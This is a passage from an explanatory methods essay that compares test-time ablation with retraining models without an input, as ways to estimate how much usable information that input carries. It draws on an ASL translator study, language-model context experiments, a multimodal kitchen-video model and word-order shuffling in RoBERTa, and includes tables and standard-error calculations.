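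Researchers who retrain a model to defend an ablation usually hope for the first pattern, which is good evidence if the new model trained well. But suppose that A is 1.0, B is 1.5, and the best possible model without the channel would have a loss of 1.2. If the new model trains badly and ends up at 1.5, the mismatch cost appears to be zero when it should be 0.3. A researcher can reduce this risk by tuning the training recipe separately for the new model, but this makes the comparison less strict.

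When C is above B, whether because the recipe was unsuitable or the training run was unlucky, B − A is a better estimate of the channel's usable information than C − A. Suppose that A is 1.0, B is 1.3 and C is 1.5. The ablated model reaches a loss of 1.3 without the channel, so if the original model is close to the best in its class, the usable information is at most about 0.3, even though C − A is 0.5.

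Whether two losses count as "near" each other depends on how much the loss varies between training runs. Training the same model again from a different random start gives a slightly different loss, so a gap between B and C means little if repeated runs of one recipe differ by as much.

### Leave-one-covariate-out

Statisticians make the same comparison when they refit a regression without one of its variables. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed a version for any prediction method, called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO (a covariate is an input variable). They fit one model with all the variables and another without the variable of interest, then subtract the full model's error on new data from the other model's. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes the method as an expected difference between two losses, which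 is C − A.

Lei and colleagues tried this kind of retraining on artificial data with 200 observations and 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. They used half of the observations to fit a linear model, with a method that also selects variables. The fitted model included 17 variables, among them all five real ones. They then refitted the model without each of the 17 in turn and measured the change in error on the other half. The likely range of the typical increase in error was well above zero for the five real variables and around zero for the other twelve.

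LOCO and shuffling can disagree on real data too. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature seemed important when they shuffled it in the trained forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it before training a new one. Other features, such as the time of year, presumably made up for most of its loss. Hooker and Mentch warn that someone who chose features by the usual shuffling method might have kept the temperature and discarded the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

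Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a variable's importance as how much better the best possible predictor performs with the variable than without it. They contrast this with measures of how much one fixed algorithm uses the variable, which can make a valuable input look unimportant because that algorithm makes little use of it. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) adopts the same definition. Williamson and colleagues allow almost any function as a predictor, so their measure describes only the data, whereas Xu and colleagues include the model's limits in their definition of usable information. For a neural network of fixed design and a limited training set, usable information is the more realistic target.

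Williamson and colleagues also explain why an imperfectly trained pair of models can still give a useful estimate. Small departures from the best predictor barely change the loss. With squared error, predictions that typically differ from the best ones by 0.1 raise the loss by only 0.01. If they differ by 0.5, the loss rises by 0.25, which is more than the entire increase from losing X₂'s information in the worked example.

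Their method gives a confidence interval for the importance of a variable, provided that both models approach the best predictors quickly enough as the data grow. Lei and colleagues make weaker assumptions, and their intervals are valid even if the models are poor, but they describe only the two models that the researcher happened to fit. For neural networks, such an interval would account for random variation in the test items but not between training runs.

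## A sign language model tested both ways

In April 2026, Karabüklü and colleagues ran inference-time ablations and controlled rearing on the same ASL translator and published both sets of scores for eleven kinds of sentence. They concluded that train-test mismatch does not fully account for the ablation results. The scores give that conclusion some support for numbers but very little for wh-questions and conditionals. The scores cannot settle the question for the hands, because the team never retrained the translator on input with the hands removed.

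### The translator and the test

The translator consists of two networks. SHuBERT converts a video into one list of numbers per frame, and ByT5 converts those lists into English. Gueuwou, Du and colleagues (*SHuBERT*, 2024) trained SHuBERT on about 984 hours of ASL video, then joined it to ByT5, a language model already trained on text in many languages.

One of SHuBERT's four channels, the body pose, lists coordinates for the nose, shoulders, elbows and wrists, so it still tracks the head's position when the face crop is missing. An image network called DINOv2 converts each face or hand crop into 384 numbers. Gueuwou and colleagues grey out everything in the face crop except the eyes and mouth, then blur the result to give the signer some privacy, so the crop is partly blank even in normal use.

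To train SHuBERT, Gueuwou and colleagues grouped each channel's frames into 256 clusters by similarity. They hid random three-frame spans of each channel, each about a fifth of a second long, and had the network predict which cluster each hidden frame belonged to.

Karabüklü and colleagues tested the result on ASL Minimal Translation Pairs, a dataset they built for the purpose. It has 1,275 videos, each with a correct and an altered translation, and includes the number test. Accuracy is again the share of pairs in which the translator assigns a higher probability to the correct translation. The dataset covers nine linguistic phenomena. Karabüklü and colleagues split two of them by whether the hands help mark the phenomenon or only the face and body do, which makes eleven subsets of 50 to 170 videos.

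This kind of accuracy depends on which English sentences the translator favours as well as on what it gets from the video. Yes/no questions show this most clearly, because the translator nearly always picks the statement over the matching question. It picks the statement for 97% of signed statements, but it picks the question for only 4% of signed questions when the hands help to mark them, and 9% when they don't. Averaged over statements and questions, its accuracy is about 52%, so the 97% reflects almost no skill. These three subsets contain 300 of the 1,275 videos, and their scores hardly change whatever Karabüklü and colleagues remove.

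### Eight ablations

Karabüklü and colleagues removed channels from the original translator in eight ways. Three removed the eyes and eyebrows, the mouth, or the whole face. Three more removed the hands alone, the hands and mouth, or the hands and whole face. The last two kept only the face or only the hands.

Removing the hands lowered accuracy by far the most. Accuracy fell from 87% to 61% on numbers, and from 78% to 49% on fingerspelling, in which the signer spells out a word letter by letter. It fell from 63% to 51% on classifiers, which are handshapes that stand for a category of thing, such as a group of people. The unweighted average over the eleven subsets fell from 63.3% to 51.1%, while removing the whole face lowered it only to 61.5%.

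They also had the translator generate its own translations and scored them with BLEURT, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. Averaging their figures over the eleven subsets gives 0.47 with all channels, 0.45 without the face, 0.39 with only the hands, and 0.27 without the hands.

Some of the falls in accuracy are misleadingly large. Without hands or face, accuracy was 28% when the signer made a positive statement and the altered translation was negative, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When the signer made a negative statement and the altered translation was positive, it was 68%. The translator favoured the negative sentence, choosing it about 70% of the time in both subsets, and could barely tell positive statements from negative ones. The average of the two subsets, 48%, is a better measure of that ability than either figure alone. With all channels, the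 average is 72.5%.

Removing facial cues had small and unexpected effects. Removing the eyes and eyebrows lowered accuracy on wh-questions ("why", "where" and so on) only from 75% to 74%, although ASL marks these questions with lowered brows as well as with the hands. On numbers, where the hands are the main cue, accuracy fell by nine points without the mouth and by ten without the whole face. Karabüklü and colleagues concluded that the translator depends heavily on the hands and often misses cues from the face and body.

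### Two retrained translators

To test whether unfamiliar input had produced these results, Karabüklü and colleagues trained two new versions of SHuBERT, one without the face and one with only the hands. They kept the original settings for the later training with ByT5, which used roughly 800,000 loosely matched pairs of video and English text and then about 200,000 better matched pairs.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Ablated" scores come from the original translator and "retrained" scores from the new ones.

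| Kind of sentence | Videos | All channels | No face, ablated | No face, retrained | Hands only, ablated | Hands only, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 119 | 87 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| Fingerspelling | 170 | 78 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| Classifiers | 150 | 63 | 59 | 63 | 53 | 58 |
| Wh-questions | 123 | 75 | 76 | 54 | 72 | 63 |
| Negative sentences | 104 | 80 | 77 | 81 | 71 | 76 |
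| Positive sentences | 104 | 65 | 66 | 62 | 53 | 62 |
| Conditionals marked partly by the hands | 155 | 70 | 70 | 89 | 72 | 61 |
| Conditionals marked only by face and body | 50 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 46 |
| Statements | 150 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Yes/no questions marked partly by the hands | 57 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Yes/no questions marked only by face and body | 93 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
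| Unweighted mean | | 63.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 59.1 | 55.4 |

Karabüklü and colleagues based their conclusion on finding no consistent improvement after retraining. They noted that wh-questions and conditionals behaved differently and left the reasons for future work.

The paper is right that retraining brings no consistent improvement. When the face was removed, retraining raised seven of the eleven scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. When only the hands were kept, it raised four and lowered seven. The means differ by one point with the face removed and by about four with only the hands.

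But the means are close partly because large changes cancel out. Without the face, retraining lowered accuracy on wh-questions by 22 points and raised it by 19 on conditionals that the hands help to mark. The average absolute difference between the two designs is about six points without the face and eight with only the hands, which is larger than most of the effects Karabüklü and colleagues were trying to check.

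### How much of the disagreement is sampling error?

A different set of videos would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p on N videos, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), and for the difference between two accuracies measured on separate sets of N videos it is:

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / N)

Karabüklü and colleagues tested whether each condition differed significantly from the translator with all channels, but they did not test the two designs against each other. Their tests therefore cannot establish whether the designs differ. An ablated score and a retrained score can both differ significantly from 87% and also from each other. The two scores can also be nearly equal even though one differs significantly from 87% and the other falls just short of significance.

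On 123 videos of wh-questions without the face, the accuracies are 76% and 54%. The 22-point gap is 3.7 times its standard error of 5.9 points. On 155 videos of conditionals marked partly by the hands, the accuracies are 70% and 89%. The 19-point gap is 4.3 times its standard error of 4.5 points.

These figures are approximate because the formula assumes the two translators were tested on separate sets of videos (an unpaired comparison), when both were tested on the same set. If two models tend to score low on the same items, some of the variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends working from the difference on each item where practicable. In a typical case from Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the standard error of the difference between two language models on a 164-question programming test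 is about 6 points unpaired and 4 points paired.

An exact paired calculation requires the result for every video, but the accuracies alone put an upper limit on the standard error of the gap. The standard error is largest if the two translators were right on as few of the same videos as possible. Even then, the gap would be about 3.0 standard errors for wh-questions and 3.8 for conditionals, so chance in the choice of videos is a poor explanation for either.

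The one other large gap is on conditionals marked only by the face and body, where the hands-only translators scored 76% when ablated and 46% when retrained. With only 50 videos, the unpaired standard error is 9.3 points, so the gap is 3.2 standard errors. Three of the table's 22 possible comparisons between the designs show gaps of more than three standard errors, far more than the roughly one in 370 expected from sampling error.

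The true standard errors could be somewhat larger than these, because videos of the same signer or from the same recording tend to be easy or hard together, and the formula treats every video as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error for test items that come in related groups. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs. The table has one score per condition and no spread, which suggests that Karabüklü and colleagues trained each translator once. That is understandable, given that Gueuwou and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics processors to train SHuBERT alone.

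### Reading the three large gaps

On wh-questions without the face, the retrained translator scored 54% and the ablated one scored 76%. If both received the same faceless input, the retrained translator failed to learn something it could have learned, so its 21-point deficit against the translator with all channels is a bad estimate of what the face contributes.

The new translator may still have been good in general. Training lowers the average loss over whole translations, and a translator could do well by that standard while getting wh-questions wrong. BLEURT scores would help show how good it was overall, but Karabüklü and colleagues report them only for the ablations.

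The result for conditionals is stranger, because the translator trained without faces scored 89%, well above the 70% of the original translator with every channel available. Extra information should not hurt a well-trained model, so something else must have changed between the two. The translator trained without faces may just choose sentences with "if" more often. The correct translation in this subset always contains a condition, and the dataset has no matching subset in which the conditional sentence is the wrong answer, so that tendency would raise the score even if the translator were no better at interpreting the signing.

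If the new translator simply had a general tendency to output "if", it should also have done better on conditionals marked only by the face and body. Its accuracy on those was 72%, hardly above the ablated translator's 70%. Perhaps it learned to read the hand signs for conditionals more reliably because its input didn't include the face, but it is hard to say with only 50 videos in the comparison subset.

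That subset also produced the gap between 76% for the ablated translator and 46% for the retrained one, but the gap probably doesn't show that retraining exposed a loss ablation had missed. The ablated translator received only the hands, which according to the annotation do not mark the condition in these videos, so it can't have been using the marker. It still chose the conditional sentence more often than it did with all channels, probably because the rest of the sentence or the wording of the English led it to favor that version. The retrained translator's 46% is close to chance, which is about what a translator would score without the marker or a useful preference.

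### No consistent difference is not equality

For the other phenomena, the two designs gave similar scores, but with small samples this is compatible with quite large differences, so it doesn't establish that mismatch had little effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result is an absence of evidence for a difference, and can occur when a real effect is hard to detect with the data available.

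Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends that researchers who want to argue that an effect is negligible first decide on the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject differences above that limit and one to reject differences below its negative. The usual version is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between these two limits.

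Karabüklü and colleagues' case is strongest for numbers. Removing the face lowered accuracy by ten points under ablation and eleven after retraining, so the estimated drop due to mismatch is minus one point. Suppose a mismatch drop would have to be at least five points, half the fall under ablation, to change anyone's interpretation. The unpaired standard error is 5.5 points, so the 90% interval for the mismatch drop runs from about −10 to +8 points. This interval extends beyond five points on both sides of zero, and the data are still compatible with a mismatch drop of eight points, most of the fall under ablation.

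Showing equivalence to within five points would take many more videos. If the two translators were equally accurate, an unpaired comparison would need about 1,200 videos of numbers to have an 80% chance of showing this, almost as many as the whole dataset contains. Pairing could reduce that to about 340 if the translators' results differed on only one video in ten.

Combining phenomena gives a somewhat clearer estimate. Karabüklü and colleagues report that accuracy on numbers, fingerspelling, classifiers and positive sentences fell significantly without the face, with only the hands, or in both conditions. With only the hands, ablation lowered accuracy on these four by an average of 11 points. Retraining recovered an average of two of those points, with an unpaired standard error of 2.9, so the 95% interval for the average loss due to mismatch runs from about −4 to +8 points. The best guess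 is that mismatch accounts for a small part of the fall, but the data are consistent with anything from none of it to about 70%. The estimate is also probably a little high, because choosing the phenomena with the largest falls favours those whose ablated scores were low by chance.

Poor training may have hidden a loss of accuracy from the mismatch, and more videos would not rule this out. This would be unlikely if the new translators had performed well throughout, but the wh-questions suggest that a shortfall of about 20 points on one phenomenon can happen here. The accuracies cannot show whether smaller shortfalls affected the other phenomena.

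### Did both designs remove the same thing?

The comparison also assumes that the ablated and retrained translators received the same input, but Karabüklü and colleagues describe the removal of a channel in two ways. They describe the ablations as greying out regions of the video frames, either at inference time or during training. But they describe the retraining as masking out the features of the missing channel, which would normally mean the numbers that DINOv2 computes from a crop. They may have used two procedures, or one that they described loosely.

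Greying out a crop and masking its features could affect the original translator differently. DINOv2 still computes features from a grey crop, whereas masking replaces the features with fixed values. SHuBERT's original training included short masked spans throughout, so masked features might disrupt it less than a grey crop would, though that training rarely if ever removed a channel for an entire video.

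The two operations can also remove different information. Many ASL signs bring a hand to the mouth or chin, so the crop of that hand may include part of the face. Greying the face in the frame before cropping would remove it from both the face crop and the hand crop. Masking the features of the face channel would leave part of the face visible in the hand crop, and a translator trained without the face channel could still learn from it.

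Neither description quite fits the body pose, which consists of coordinates and has no pixels to grey out, so the hands-only ablation must have replaced it with something else.

Faces could also have entered the retraining through the prediction targets. SHuBERT learns by predicting clusters for all four channels, including the face. Karabüklü and colleagues mention masking the input but not the targets. If the face clusters stayed among the targets, the new SHuBERT was learning to infer the face from the hands and body, and part of its training signal still came from faces.

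Parts of the system were also pretrained. The DINOv2 networks had learned from intact crops, five million of faces and five million of hands, and ByT5 had learned from ordinary text. This probably matters less for the face than it might seem, because the face network can pass on nothing useful about a signer whose face is hidden, and ByT5 had never processed a face. But all three translators inherited ByT5's biases among English sentences, which may be why each of them favours statements over yes/no questions so strongly. The retraining therefore measures what the face adds to a system already trained on English text and images of hands.

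### The missing translator without hands

Removing the hands produced the largest ablation effects, and it is also the ablation where mismatch is most plausible. Gueuwou and colleagues' face crops are mostly grey in ordinary use, so greying the eyes and mouth as well is a fairly modest change. The hand crops are ordinary pictures of hands, so an entirely grey one is a much bigger departure from training, and removing the hands greys out two of the four channels at once.

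A translator trained without hand crops might also learn to use the remaining inputs. The pose includes the wrists, so it would still show where the hands were and how they moved, and mouthing might help identify some of the words. The original translator could not learn to give those cues more weight under ablation, so its 26-point fall on numbers may overstate the information that only the hands provide, perhaps by a lot.

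Gueuwou and colleagues tried something like this on a small scale. They trained translators on different combinations of channels without first training SHuBERT, and scored them with BLEU, which measures matching sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores were 0.6 for the face alone, 0.2 for the hands alone, 0.8 for the pose alone, 2.1 for the hands and pose together, and 2.4 for all channels. The hands scored lowest, but no one who knows ASL would accept that they are the least informative channel. All these translators were very bad (the full system scores 16.2 on the same dataset), and Gueuwou and colleagues stress how small the experiment was. The increase from 2.1 to 2.4 is weak evidence that the face adds a little to the other channels.

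The original translator clearly relies on the hands. Without them, its fingerspelling accuracy falls to chance, as expected, because the letters are handshapes. A translator retrained without the hands would let us estimate how much of the drop in the other phenomena is due to lost information. Without that estimate, the comparison between hands and face is lopsided.

### How well the translator uses the face

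The claim that the translator makes weak use of facial grammar rests on scores that held steady without the eyes and eyebrows, both on wh-questions and on the conditionals marked only by the face and body. Mismatch cannot easily explain a steady score, so the claim does not depend on the retraining.

Raised brows are a main cue for yes/no questions in ASL, yet removing them made no difference. This result adds little, because the translator was already getting more than nine in ten of these questions wrong and its score could hardly fall. It translated them as statements even with the brows available, and retraining without the face left the same bias in place.

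"Facial" has a narrow meaning here. Removing the face crop leaves the nose coordinates in the pose, so the translator could still detect a headshake or the head moving forward. Accuracy on negative sentences, which ASL marks with both the hands and a headshake, was 77% without the face crop and 71% without either the face crop or the pose. The original translator may therefore use the headshake to some extent, but a six-point difference on 104 videos is well within sampling error.

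Eyebrows may still be useful to translators of this kind. Karabüklü and colleagues retrained with the whole face removed, but never with only the eyes and eyebrows removed, and only 50 conditionals could have shown a loss. A translator trained on more questions and conditionals, or trained to tell them apart, might use the eyebrows a good deal.

The numbers are the best evidence that the face supplies any information. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both designs, the mouth accounted for most of the ablation effect, and mouthing is a plausible mechanism. The confidence interval is wide enough that mismatch could still have contributed, but there is no evidence that it did.

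Uni-Sign, another translation model, shows a similar pattern. It works from the coordinates of 69 points on the signer. In *Lost in Expression*, Sazonov, Gurbuz and Malaia (2026) adapted it to Saudi Sign Language and applied integrated gradients, which moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the real pose and adds up how strongly the output responds to each coordinate along the way. In translation, the hands received 71.9% of the total, the body 25.2% and the face 2.8%, although the face supplied 18 of the 69 points.

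This is a measure of reliance, and its baseline, a pose of all zeros, is as unnatural as a grey face. Uni-Sign's face channel also contains no points for the eyes or eyebrows, so Sazonov and colleagues could not have trained it to use the brows. Some of the signers wore veils, which made the remaining face points unreliable. The model had also largely memorised its training sentences, scoring 82 BLEU on a random split of the data and 2 on sentences absent from its training data. A model that can identify a whole sentence from hand movements gains little in training by learning what the face adds.

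## Studies in which the two designs disagree

For most kinds of ASL sentence, the ablated and retrained translators' scores were too close, and the videos too few, to show whether the two designs disagreed. O'Connor and Andreas found a much clearer disagreement in 2021, when they studied how language models use distant text. An earlier study of the same question had used only ablation.

### Distant words in a language model

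In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied how much a language model uses text well before the word it is predicting. Their model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained it on ordinary news articles or Wikipedia text and altered the earlier words only at test time.

Removing all but the most recent 150 words of news, or 250 of Wikipedia, raised the LSTM's perplexity by only 1%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this adds about 0.01 to the loss. Shuffling all the words more than 50 back had almost no effect, but replacing them with a random passage from the training text did have an effect. The LSTM was therefore using the distant words but not their order.

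Khandelwal and colleagues also tested which types of words matter. Deleting the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from all but the last five words of context raised perplexity by about 65%, while deleting as many words at random raised it by 17%. Random deletion also leaves ungrammatical text, so the gap is good evidence that the LSTM relies on content words. Deleting the remaining words, such as "the" and "of", raised perplexity by about 15%, much the same as random deletion. This result is harder to interpret, since a model trained only on complete sentences might do worse on any text with missing words.

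Khandelwal and colleagues knowingly accepted the train-test mismatch because they wanted to study a model trained in the standard way. They described their losses as upper bounds that training on altered text would probably lower. Such a bound is informative when it is close to zero, at least about a well-trained model, but a bound of 15% is compatible with the deleted words carrying no useful information.

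O'Connor and Andreas did the extra training. For each alteration, they trained a new model from scratch on WikiText-103, a dataset of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early transformer language model. They altered a block of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and left the text after it intact. Their "mid-range" results are for predictions of the first 256 tokens after the block, and their "long-range" results are for the next 256.

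To compare alterations, they calculated how much of the block's usable information each one destroyed:

ablated information = (loss with the block altered − loss with the block intact) / (loss with no information from the block − loss with the block intact)

The ratio divides the increase in loss from altering the block by the increase from removing it entirely. Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the block intact and 3.10 without it. If a model trained and tested on blocks reduced to their nouns has a loss of 3.02, keeping only the nouns has removed 20% of the usable information. A ratio of zero means the alteration removed no usable information, and a ratio of 100% means the altered block was no better than no block.

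Shuffling all the words in the block removed 41% of the usable information at mid range and 84% at long range. Shuffling them only within each sentence removed less than 15% at either range. So it helps to know which words appeared together in a sentence, but their order within the sentence adds little. Keeping only the nouns removed 20% at mid range (the abstract gives a figure below 15%). Keeping all the content words gave the negative long-range ratio mentioned earlier.

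O'Connor and Andreas then repeated many of these alterations at test time only, as Khandelwal and colleagues had done. Light shuffling, such as rearranging words within groups of three, still did little damage. But deleting words did much more harm than it had after retraining, and the extra harm came from the mismatch between training and test inputs.

One plausible explanation is that a language model uses the style of a passage to predict what comes next. After several hundred nouns in a row, it might predict another noun and assign a low probability to an ordinary sentence. A model trained on such blocks would have learned that normal text always follows them. O'Connor and Andreas did not test this explanation, but it would explain why deletion did more harm than light shuffling, which keeps the usual mixture of words.

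### Making the baseline familiar

The test-time version needed a "no information" condition for the denominator, so O'Connor and Andreas replaced the whole block with padding tokens, which are blanks that fill unused space. A model that had never been trained on long runs of padding might respond badly to them, so they trained the model for this experiment on text in which padding replaced a random amount of the distant context.

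This matters because an unfamiliar baseline makes every alteration look milder. In the example above, suppose that a block of nouns raises the loss to 3.08 when the model has not trained on such blocks. With familiar padding and a baseline of 3.10, the ratio is 80%. If the padding were unfamiliar and raised the baseline to 3.40, the ratio would be 20%, the same as for the retrained model. The two designs would seem to agree, but only because unfamiliarity had inflated both the numerator and the denominator.

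When the baseline is familiar to the model, a test-time ratio can exceed 100%, which would mean that the altered text was worse for the model than having no distant text. After retraining, a ratio above 100% would suggest that the new model had trained poorly.

### How far to trust the retrained figures

O'Connor and Andreas suspect that overfitting produced the negative ratio for content words. If so, the effect should shrink with more training text, and 100 million words is a small training set for a language model.

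Overfitting could also have made some of the other ratios too low. Deleting everything except the nouns would reduce overfitting, and this benefit would offset some of the harm from losing the information in the deleted words. So the true figure for nouns could be somewhat higher than 20%.

Small denominators are another problem, particularly at long range. If the whole block reduces loss by only 0.02, a difference of 0.005 between two training runs changes the ratio by 25 percentage points. The ratio is convenient for comparing alterations, but it doesn't show the absolute size of their effects.

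Two studies appear to conflict over word order. Khandelwal and colleagues found that shuffling distant words had almost no effect on an LSTM, while O'Connor and Andreas found that it removed 84% of the usable information at long range in a transformer. Part of the conflict may come from measuring the effect as a change in loss in one case and as a share of usable information in the other. If the distant block reduced loss by 0.01, roughly as it did for the LSTM, losing 84% of that benefit would raise loss by 0.0084, which is too small to see on most graphs. The transformer may also have learned to use distant word order when the LSTM had not.

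### A video model that copes with missing signals

The disagreement can also go the other way. Li and Torralba (2025), in *MultiModal Action Conditioned Video Generation*, trained a model to predict the next eight frames of a video of someone working in a kitchen. The model receives the previous four frames and sensor recordings of the person's hand pose, body pose, hand force and muscle activity. It has about 336 million weights and produces images of 64 by 64 pixels.

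Li and Torralba removed each of the four signals in turn, once at test time only and once from training as well. They scored the predictions with several measures, and lower is better for those in the table below. Pixel error is the average squared difference between predicted and real pixels. LPIPS uses a neural network to compare images in a way meant to match human judgement. FVD (Fréchet video distance) compares the generated videos as a group with real ones to measure how realistic they look overall.

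| Signal removed | Pixel error, ablated | Pixel error, retrained | LPIPS, ablated | LPIPS, retrained | FVD, ablated | FVD, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.276 | 0.276 | 203.5 | 203.5 |
| Hand pose | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.304 | 0.314 | 205.1 | 264.0 |
| Hand force | 0.113 | 0.129 | 0.307 | 0.317 | 205.0 | 256.3 |
| Body pose | 0.115 | 0.137 | 0.304 | 0.322 | 205.6 | 273.1 |
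| Muscle activity | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.291 | 0.311 | 204.7 | 217.1 |

The retrained model did worse than the ablated one in every row and on every measure. Retraining without hand pose raised the pixel error by 0.028, which suggests that hand pose matters more than any other signal. Ablating it raised the error by only 0.001, so the ablations alone would have suggested that it barely matters.

Li and Torralba call the test-time drop "very minimal" and credit the way their model combines the signals. It converts each signal into a list of 1,024 numbers and takes a weighted average at each position in the list, giving exponentially more weight to larger numbers. Suppose that, at one position, hand force and muscle activity are both 2 and the two poses are both 0. The weighted average is 1.76. Without muscle activity, it only falls to 1.57, because force still supplies a 2. If force had been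 the only signal with a 2, removing it would have reduced the average from 1.42 to zero. The model can therefore tolerate the loss of a signal when another signal carries the same information at the same position.

This is a good explanation of why ablation did little harm, but not of why retraining did so much harm. The retrained models have the same averaging mechanism and the same three signals, so they could in principle have matched the ablated model. Li and Torralba take the gap as confirming that training on many signals is worthwhile. That may well be good practical advice, and a model can certainly learn something from a signal in training that still helps it afterwards. But because C is above B, the retrained scores overstate how much usable information the missing signal carries.

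### Signs of trouble in the retrained scores

Other results also suggest that the retrained scores are a poor guide to how much information a signal carries. Li and Torralba trained models on single signals, and the pixel error was 0.120 with only hand force, 0.127 with only body pose, and 0.134 with only muscle activity. The model trained on all three, without hand pose, had an error of 0.138, worse than any of the single-signal models, even though it had strictly more information than each of them.

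On LPIPS and FVD, though, the model with three signals beat the models with one. Pixel error may be part of the problem, because a blurred prediction can score better than a sharp one that puts the hand in slightly the wrong place. The expected order of the three losses (A ≤ C ≤ B) also holds only for the loss that training minimises, and none of these measures is exactly that loss, so each is weak evidence on its own.

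The ablations also look more harmful when damage is measured by LPIPS rather than pixel error. By LPIPS, removing a signal at test time did 43% to 76% of the damage that retraining did, depending on the signal. By pixel error, it did 4% to 27%. Retraining did more damage by both measures, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which one is used.

The test-time effects are also too small to rank the signals. The main results are for one person whom Li and Torralba kept out of training. When they repeated the experiment with two other people kept out instead, the pixel error with every signal available was 0.112 for one and 0.115 for the other. Changing the test subject, and therefore the training data, made as much difference as removing a signal. They report one score per condition and do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

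The result for muscle activity is more believable because Li and Torralba found that muscle activity was highly correlated with hand force in the data, and training without it reduced performance the least on every measure. Training without hand force reduced performance more, even though muscle activity remained. This would make sense if hand force captures most of the information in muscle activity, but muscle activity captures much less of the information in hand force. The force sensors supply 1,024 readings per hand, while the muscle sensors supply eight per arm. With eight readings, a model might be able to infer how hard someone is gripping, but not which part of the hand is touching the pan.

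### Word order during training and at test

Researchers studying word order have shuffled both training text and test text, but usually in separate studies. The two methods answer different questions, although their results look alike at first.

*Out of Order* (2020) reports experiments with the test-time version, in which models trained on normal sentences were tested on sentences with shuffled words. The test sentences came from GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. Performance dropped little on many of them, including judging whether a film review is positive and whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. It dropped more on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

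CoLA is an odd case for any ablation of word order because shuffling a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, which changes the correct answer as well as the input. If the experimenter kept the original label, a model that rightly rejected the shuffled sentence would be marked wrong.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, studied RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Researchers pre-train it on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it a little further on each task. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words within every pre-training sentence so that no word kept its original position, then fine-tuned and tested the model on normal sentences.

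The model pre-trained on shuffled text scored only 3.3 percentage points lower, on average, than one pre-trained on normal text. The gap was about 0.3 points on the Quora questions and less than five points on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing when they share nearly all their words, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". When Sinha and colleagues drew words at random according to their frequency, which also removed the grouping into sentences, the average gap grew to 18 points. Most of what pre-training contributes to these tasks therefore comes from which words occur together.

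The model receives real word order in fine-tuning and at test, so this isn't controlled rearing in the matched sense. Sinha and colleagues point out that its good score could mean either that the tasks don't require word order or that the model learned what it needed about order during fine-tuning.

Another of their models helps to separate them. They pre-trained, fine-tuned and tested a version of RoBERTa without the part that records each word's position. This model never had access to word order, so it comes much closer to the matched design. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the tasks.

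| Task | Normal pre-training | Shuffled pre-training | No word positions at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 91.3 | about 91 | 87.8 |
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |

A model can do nearly as well on the Quora questions without any word order, so it is unsurprising that one pre-trained on shuffled text succeeds there. On PAWS, however, the model without word positions scored about the same as one with no pre-training (56.6%), as expected when the two sentences contain the same words. PAWS therefore requires word order, and the model pre-trained on shuffled text must have learned most of what it needed during fine-tuning, unless the shuffling preserved some of the original order.

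The 37-point gap on PAWS is convincing because of how the test works, but the gaps on other tasks probably exaggerate the value of word order. A transformer without positions can't tell the blanks in a passage apart, so it has to make the same prediction for all of them, which makes pre-training on hidden words nearly useless. The model's scores on most tasks were close to those of a model with random starting weights, so it had lost most of the benefit of pre-training along with word order.

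### Did the shuffling remove word order?

*Word Order Does Matter* (2022) presents evidence that the shuffling was incomplete. RoBERTa processes rare words in pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. From these pieces, the model could learn that neighbouring positions are related and later apply this to normal sentences.

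This helps explain why the model trained on shuffled text did far better than the one without positions. If the order in the training text had been entirely random, position information should have been of little use. Some weaker clues would have survived even a perfect shuffle, because sentence length is related to which words a sentence contains.

*Word Order Does Matter* also reports language tests that require more knowledge of word order than fine-tuning alone can supply. Sinha and colleagues had similarly found that models trained on shuffled text did worse when their grammatical knowledge was tested directly, without fine-tuning. So the 3.3-point average is specific to the tasks they chose and to the amount of normal text each task provided for fine-tuning. A model tested straight after pre-training on shuffled text might perform very differently.

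### Why the direction differs

The results become easier to reconcile once one asks what the ablated model received and how well the new models trained.

| Study | Input to the ablated model | Other sources of the missing information | Question that the retrained models address |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and Andreas | Lists of words unlike anything in its training | The remaining words and the nearby text | How much usable information the deleted words add |
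| Li and Torralba | Three of its usual four signals | The other signals, especially force for muscle activity | What performance to expect from the same training recipe with fewer sensors |
| Sinha and colleagues, beside *Out of Order* | Shuffled sentences | The words themselves, on many tasks | Whether a model needs word order during pre-training |

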